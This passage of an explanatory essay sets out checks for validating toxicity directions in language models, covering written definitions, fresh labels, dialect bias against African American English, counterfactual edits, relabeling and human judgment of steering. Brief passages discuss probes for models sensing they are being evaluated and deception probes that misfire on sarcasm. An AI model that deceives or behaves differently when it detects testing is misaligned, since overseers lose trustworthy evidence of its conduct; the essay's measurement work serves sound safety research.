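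Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied these ideas to computer systems and pointed out that measurement errors can differ between groups. On dating sites, for example, men and women both exaggerate their height, but men do it more often and by more. Averaging over more profiles doesn't remove that difference, just as collecting more labels from a biased labeler doesn't remove the bias.

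These works and some newer ones suggest seven checks for a concept direction. The order matters because the later checks depend on the definition and labels from the first two. Nobody seems to have run all seven on a toxicity direction.

### Write the definition first

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels: a broad idea, an explicit definition, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements. They complain that AI researchers often skip the definition. Annotators then have to supply it themselves, and their versions may contradict each other.

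The paper's running example is text that demeans social groups. A researcher first chooses which groups to cover, then lists observable patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Members of those groups can object at this point, before labeling starts and without knowing any machine learning. In a real project by the same researchers, the list had left out calling people with disabilities "inspirational".

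For a harm direction, the definition should settle difficult cases in advance, such as whether a friendly slur or a quoted insult counts, and whether it matters if the person addressed is hurt or only if a stranger would be. If several people apply the definition to twenty such cases and disagree because the wording is unclear, it isn't ready. The definition should also match the annotators' instructions, which Perspective's definition did not.

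A clear definition can still be the wrong one for the job, and writing it down doesn't show whether any labels follow it.

### Collect fresh labels

The next step is to have people label a few hundred new texts according to the definition. They should see the context that the definition makes relevant, but not the classifier's output, which could influence them. Some annotators should belong to the communities whose language they judge, since in-group and out-group annotators have read emotions in African American English differently. The texts should include some that the classifier did not flag, so that the audit can find harm the classifier missed.

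In the example of 1,000 texts, the labeler wrongly flags 25% of the harmless AAE texts but only 5% of the harmless standard English ones. If a probe copies the labeler exactly, testing it against correct fresh labels would reveal the same error rates.

| Texts | Probe agrees with the labeler | Probe agrees with the fresh labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 90.8% |
| 800 in standard English | 100% | 94% |
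| 200 in AAE | 100% | 78% |

The probe looks perfect on the labeler's test, but it misclassifies 48 standard English texts and 44 AAE texts, even though there are four times as many standard English texts.

An audit doesn't need to be large to find a gap of this size. With 200 harmless texts in each dialect, we would expect the probe to flag 50 in AAE and 10 in standard English. The gap is 20 percentage points, and its standard error is

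√(0.25 × 0.75 / 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.034

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 13 to 27 points. Since a fifth of the texts are harmful, finding 200 harmless ones in each dialect requires labeling about 250 in each, or 500 in total. Sampling each dialect separately is better because a random sample of 500 texts from the whole collection would include only about 80 harmless ones in AAE, which would widen the interval to about 10 to 30 points.

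The audit can't find mistakes that the new annotators share with the old labeler. Suppose the annotators wrongly mark 16 of the 160 harmless AAE texts in the example as harmful, all among the 40 that the labeler flagged. The audit then counts 24 false alarms among the 144 texts they marked harmless, or 17%, and the measured gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.

Recruiting in-group annotators is also slow. In Chance and colleagues' study of reclaimed slurs, 54 people signed up over about half a year, and 21 finished the task.

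### Compare the score with other measures

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by very similar methods, while validity requires agreement between very different methods. Comparing directions computed from two halves of the labeled examples therefore tests only reliability.

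A direction can differ greatly from the concept it is meant to capture. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to show whether a model senses that it is being tested. He computed them as the difference in means between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that resemble ordinary use, with 36 combinations of wording around identical tasks. Directions with the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those with different wording had a similarity of only 0.37. Adding tasks would not have reduced this dependence on wording, since a single task already gave nearly the same direction as the full set.

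The wording also changed whether measured awareness rose or fell with model size. Across the same four models, the correlation was 0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. For toxicity, the equivalent check is to compute directions with several kinds of examples and several instruction wordings, and see whether the directions rank new texts similarly.

The comparison should include measures that don't involve a language model or a toxicity classifier, such as ratings by the people addressed. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings as its main standard because model judges might share biases with the models they were judging. It also didn't let model judges rate models from their own developer.

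Poor agreement between two measures doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether they measure the same concept. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of Congress in which Perspective's F1 score against human labels for political incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. Perspective may have been inaccurate, but it also scores toxicity, which is a different concept from incivility.

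Agreement with the labeler can also be too high. Cronbach and Meehl would be suspicious of an item in a children's intelligence test that correlated 0.95 with age, because intelligence and age are supposed to be different things. A direction that represented harm perfectly would agree with the labeler in the example on only 90.8% of texts, so a direction that agrees on 100% has copied the labeler's mistakes.

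### Test separation from dialect, identity terms, profanity and topic

A measure also has to differ from measures of other things. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty. The two ratings correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently reflected how children rate their classmates more than they reflected courtesy. Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied a version of this method to 56 benchmarks.

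Validating a toxicity direction also requires measuring at least dialect, identity terms, profanity and topic. The table shows the correlations in the earlier two-property model, with no noise and a dialect vector three times as long as the harm vector.

| Score | Correlation with harm | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Least-squares probe | 0.98 | 0.19 |

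The difference in means clearly fails, because its score correlates more strongly with dialect than with harm. The probe looks acceptable across all texts, but among harmless texts it ranks every AAE text above every standard English one. We need to check harmless texts separately because some properties do correlate with harm. People often swear when they threaten someone, so the score should correlate with profanity overall, but not among texts that the fresh labels mark as harmless.

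*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes a convenient way to run many such comparisons, which is to test every probe on every concept. Each probe should have high accuracy only on its own concept, and the paper's probes did. Closely related concepts are harder to separate. In one model, *From Stories to Features* found a cosine similarity of 0.943 between the directions for warmth and empathy. To check whether such pairs can be distinguished, the researchers also computed each direction twice, from separate halves of its stories. If the two warmth directions were no more similar to each other than to the empathy direction, there would be no evidence that the directions represent two different concepts.

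Another useful check is to compare the probe with a classifier based on word frequencies. Hazenoot and colleagues found that such a classifier identified environmental sentences with 88.3% accuracy, well below their best probe's 95.1%. For sentences about corporate governance, it reached 85.6%, compared with the probe's 86.3%, so the governance probe may have learned little more than vocabulary. Noël similarly found that directions with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the published scores for test awareness, because the two groups of test examples differed in form.

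Passing these tests covers only the properties that somebody thought to measure. As Klein notes, sensitivity to anything else remains unknown.

### Change one thing at a time

Correlations come from texts that differ in many ways at once. A stricter test edits a text so that one property changes and everything else stays the same, then measures how far the score moves:

sensitivity = (average change in score when only the other property changes) / (average gap in score between texts with and without the concept)

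A sensitivity of zero means that the property has no average effect on the score, and a sensitivity of one means that it affects the score as much as the concept does. In the example, rewriting a harmless standard English text in AAE raises the probe's score by 0.16, and the gap between harmful and harmless texts is 0.81, so the probe's sensitivity is 0.16 / 0.81, or about 0.2. For the difference in means, the sensitivity is 1.22 / 0.69, or about 1.8.

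Klein measured this sensitivity for probes and difference-in-means directions trained on deliberately skewed examples. In restaurant reviews, the target was the reviewer's opinion of the service, and the edits changed only the opinion of the food. The sensitivity ranged from 0.54 to 0.83 among directions from Qwen2.5-7B that were about equally accurate. For directions that distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses', changing the person's gender gave values from 0.09 to 0.42. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which direction to choose. As a control, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which changed the scores very little.

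To fix this, Klein chose directions by their accuracy on texts that go against the usual pattern, such as biographies of male nurses and female surgeons. Including probes with the gender component removed among the candidates lowered the sensitivity for Qwen from 0.22 to 0.03, with almost no loss of accuracy. For toxicity, the equivalent texts are harmless ones in AAE and harmful ones in standard English. These texts need fresh labels because the biased labeler has marked many of the harmless AAE texts as harmful.

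Edits to test examples can also remove the concept while keeping the surface features that suggest it. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested published deception probes on sarcasm, games that required the model to give only wrong answers, and lines it recited as an actor. The probes often flagged these as deceptive, although none involves an intention to deceive. A toxicity direction needs the same kind of test with slurs used in a friendly way, quoted insults and harmless swearing.

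Good pairs are hard to make. When Klein swapped identity terms in online comments, two model judges rated only 13% of the edits in one direction and 29% in the other as changing the identity and nothing else important. Native speakers of African American English (AAE) should review any pairs that involve machine translation into or out of AAE. Even perfect pairs can't reveal a problem that occurs only in texts unlike the edited ones or that depends on facts outside the text.

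### Change the labeler and read what moves

If the fresh labels differ from the old ones, the next step is to recompute the direction with the new labels and find the texts whose rank changes most. Reading fifty of them is often more informative than the cosine similarity between the two directions. If most are friendly posts in AAE that moved down, the old direction partly encoded dialect. Polite insults that moved up would instead show that implicit harm was missing from the old labels.

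Any new sample changes a direction somewhat. Researchers can estimate how much change to expect by also recomputing the direction with the old labeler on a different sample. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives another reason to vary the examples: a feature that matches the label "honesty" in one set of contrasting examples could match a different label in another.

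An early study, *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), suggests that changing the labels is worth the effort. Zhou, Sap and colleagues used about 86,000 tweets to test several ways to stop a classifier from associating African American English (AAE) with toxicity. The table shows how often each version of the classifier wrongly flagged tweets in AAE.

| Method | False positives in AAE |
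|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% |
| Training designed to discount dialect | 16.1% |
| Training on the hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% |
| Correcting labels | 12.7% |

Researchers in one study corrected labels by having GPT-3 translate tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet had been labeled toxic but a classifier classified its translation as non-toxic, they changed the tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets. It also reduced a racial gap in a separate collection, where the original classifier had flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American users and 7.2% of those by white users. After relabeling, the rates were 10.6% and 6.9%.

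The new labels were not very independent, because the classifiers that judged the translations were trained on the original annotations. When Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the changes themselves, they agreed with 84% of them. They warned against using the method in practice and recommended recruiting AAE speakers or experts instead. The overall F1 score fell slightly, from 92.3 to 91.6, and a team that relied on that score alone would have rejected the relabeling. But the test tweets still had the old labels, so some of the apparent new mistakes may have been corrections.

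Changing the labeler reveals only the errors that the two labelers don't share. If both wrongly consider a type of insult harmless, switching from one to the other won't reveal the mistake.

### Have people judge the effects of an intervention

If researchers use the direction to steer or retrain a model, or to erase a concept from it, human raters should also compare the model's outputs with and without the intervention, in random order and without knowing which is which. They can judge separately whether each output is harmful, answers the prompt and sounds natural. AAE speakers should judge the responses to AAE prompts. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that human evaluation is less common in research on models' internal workings than in related fields.

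The comparison should cover what people want to keep as well as what they want to remove. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a system that suppresses demeaning text and, as a result, censors its advice to members of a group who want help writing about their own experiences. In a toxicity classifier's scores, the loss of this advice would show up as an improvement or not show up.

If steering reduces the quality of harmless AAE responses more than that of standard English ones, the labels may be at fault, but the steering may also be too strong, or the model may handle AAE less robustly. Repeating the intervention with a random direction of the same length, and with a direction from the corrected labels, would help separate these causes. A small test can also miss rare damage. If steering ruins 1% of responses, a sample of 100 rated responses has a 37% chance of including none of the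 ruined ones.

Human judgment matters because a direction's own score is poor evidence that the text has changed. In November 2026, *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* tested this with directions for mathematical concepts. In the larger of two models, steering raised the concept's score more than inserting one sentence about the concept did. A model judge detected the inserted sentence but detected no effect from the steering.

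### A check against exact definitions

The same study used mathematics because its concepts, unlike toxicity, have exact definitions. These definitions determine which concepts include others. For example, every square is a rectangle, but not every rectangle is a square. A direction that captured the definition of "rectangle" should reflect this asymmetry between texts about squares and texts about rectangles in general.

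The study computed difference-in-means directions for 201 concepts and tested those for which such inclusions hold. Scores fell steadily with the distance between two concepts in the network of definitions. But the scores correctly indicated which concept included the other for only 54% to 59% of the pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

In one failure, texts about the ways of rearranging three objects scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers did. A group is abelian if the order in which you combine any two elements doesn't matter. The integers under addition are abelian (2 + 3 equals 3 + 2, for example), but the rearrangements are not, because doing two of them in the opposite order can give a different result.

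The models did represent the missing information, since a linear probe could separate true from false statements about an object's category, even when the object belonged only to a broader category than the one stated (AUROC was about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one). A difference in means could also capture much of this information when computed from questions such as "Is x an abelian group?", at the token that names the object. The original recipe had instead averaged activations at the last token of whole texts. So a direction can fail a validity test because of the choice of examples or token position, even when every label is correct.

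Word statistics also predicted which concept a text was about better than the directions did, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.72 to 0.79. The relation between scores and distance disappeared once the researcher controlled for word statistics, which suggests that a direction can seem to track a concept when it is tracking vocabulary.

Harm will never be defined exactly, but a written definition still implies relations that researchers can test. If the definition counts every threat as harmful, threats should score high on the harm direction, but insults that threaten nobody should not score high on the threat direction. If it excludes quotations, a complaint that quotes a threat should score lower for harm than the threat itself. A direction could pass all these tests and still be wrong about cases the definition doesn't clearly settle.

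### When people disagree about the concept

All of these checks depend on the definition naming one concept. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes over how to measure an agreed concept, which are technical, from disputes over which concept to measure, which are about values. They argue that people should debate the second kind openly instead of hiding it in the mathematics. For example, whether it is acceptable for an outsider to use a reclaimed slur is mostly a question of values.

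In-group annotators also disagree with one another about reclaimed slurs, which affects the case for using them but doesn't mean outsiders' labels are just as good. In-group annotators may agree that a greeting is friendly but disagree about a slur between strangers, so an audit should report agreement separately for each kind of text. Cases with broad agreement can test whether the direction makes clear mistakes. The other cases should stay in the dataset, marked as contested, because dropping them would make the direction look more accurate than it is in use.

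There are three main ways to handle the contested cases. The simplest is to agree on one standard and publish who chose it and why. A forum that removes posts needs a rule its users can know in advance, and a single standard also makes results comparable. But some people will have to live with a definition they reject, usually members of smaller groups if a majority vote sets the standard.

Another option is to use a separate direction for each community. This preserves differences that an average would hide, but it requires enough labels from each community, and someone has to decide which direction applies to a conversation between members of two communities. It can also assume that a community's members all think alike, which Chance and colleagues set out to challenge.

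Separate directions can also look more different than they are. Earlier, ten probes trained on different samples of the same classifier's labels had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. If directions from two communities have a similarity of 0.20, most of the apparent difference may be sampling noise. When the noise in each direction is independent, we can estimate the similarity of the underlying directions by dividing by the similarity within each community:

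0.20 / √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.8

The communities would then differ somewhat, but far less than 0.20 suggests.

The remaining option is to report the disagreement, for instance by predicting the share of people who would object to a text. This is the most informative choice for a monitor, because a moderator can treat a post that nearly everyone finds harmful differently from one that divides people. But a share of 50% could mean that every community is split, or that everyone in one community objects and nobody in another does, so the monitor should also show the share for each community. Estimating these shares precisely requires many annotators. If three of six people object, the standard error is about 20 percentage points.

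A monitor can show disagreement, but a steered model has to write something, and what it writes will favor one side. Anyone who uses a direction to steer or retrain a model therefore has to choose a standard, or let users choose among several.

There are also privacy problems. The context that annotators need can include private conversations, and recruiting in-group annotators means asking about identity. Chance and colleagues' screening survey, for example, asked about race, pronouns and sexuality. The people whom answering could harm most may decline to take part, which would bias the labels in a way that nobody could measure.

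Collecting personal information is easier to justify for an audit than for everyday use. A deployed monitor that tries to infer from a profile whether someone is gay might wrongly flag fewer friendly uses of slurs, but it would also create a record that could endanger that person. For an audit, a few hundred people could agree to share conversations, with names removed and a date set for deleting the data. The results would show how often a text-only direction errs for lack of context, without giving the deployed system anyone's profile. If the error rate were too high, the developer could limit what the system does automatically before deciding to collect more personal information.
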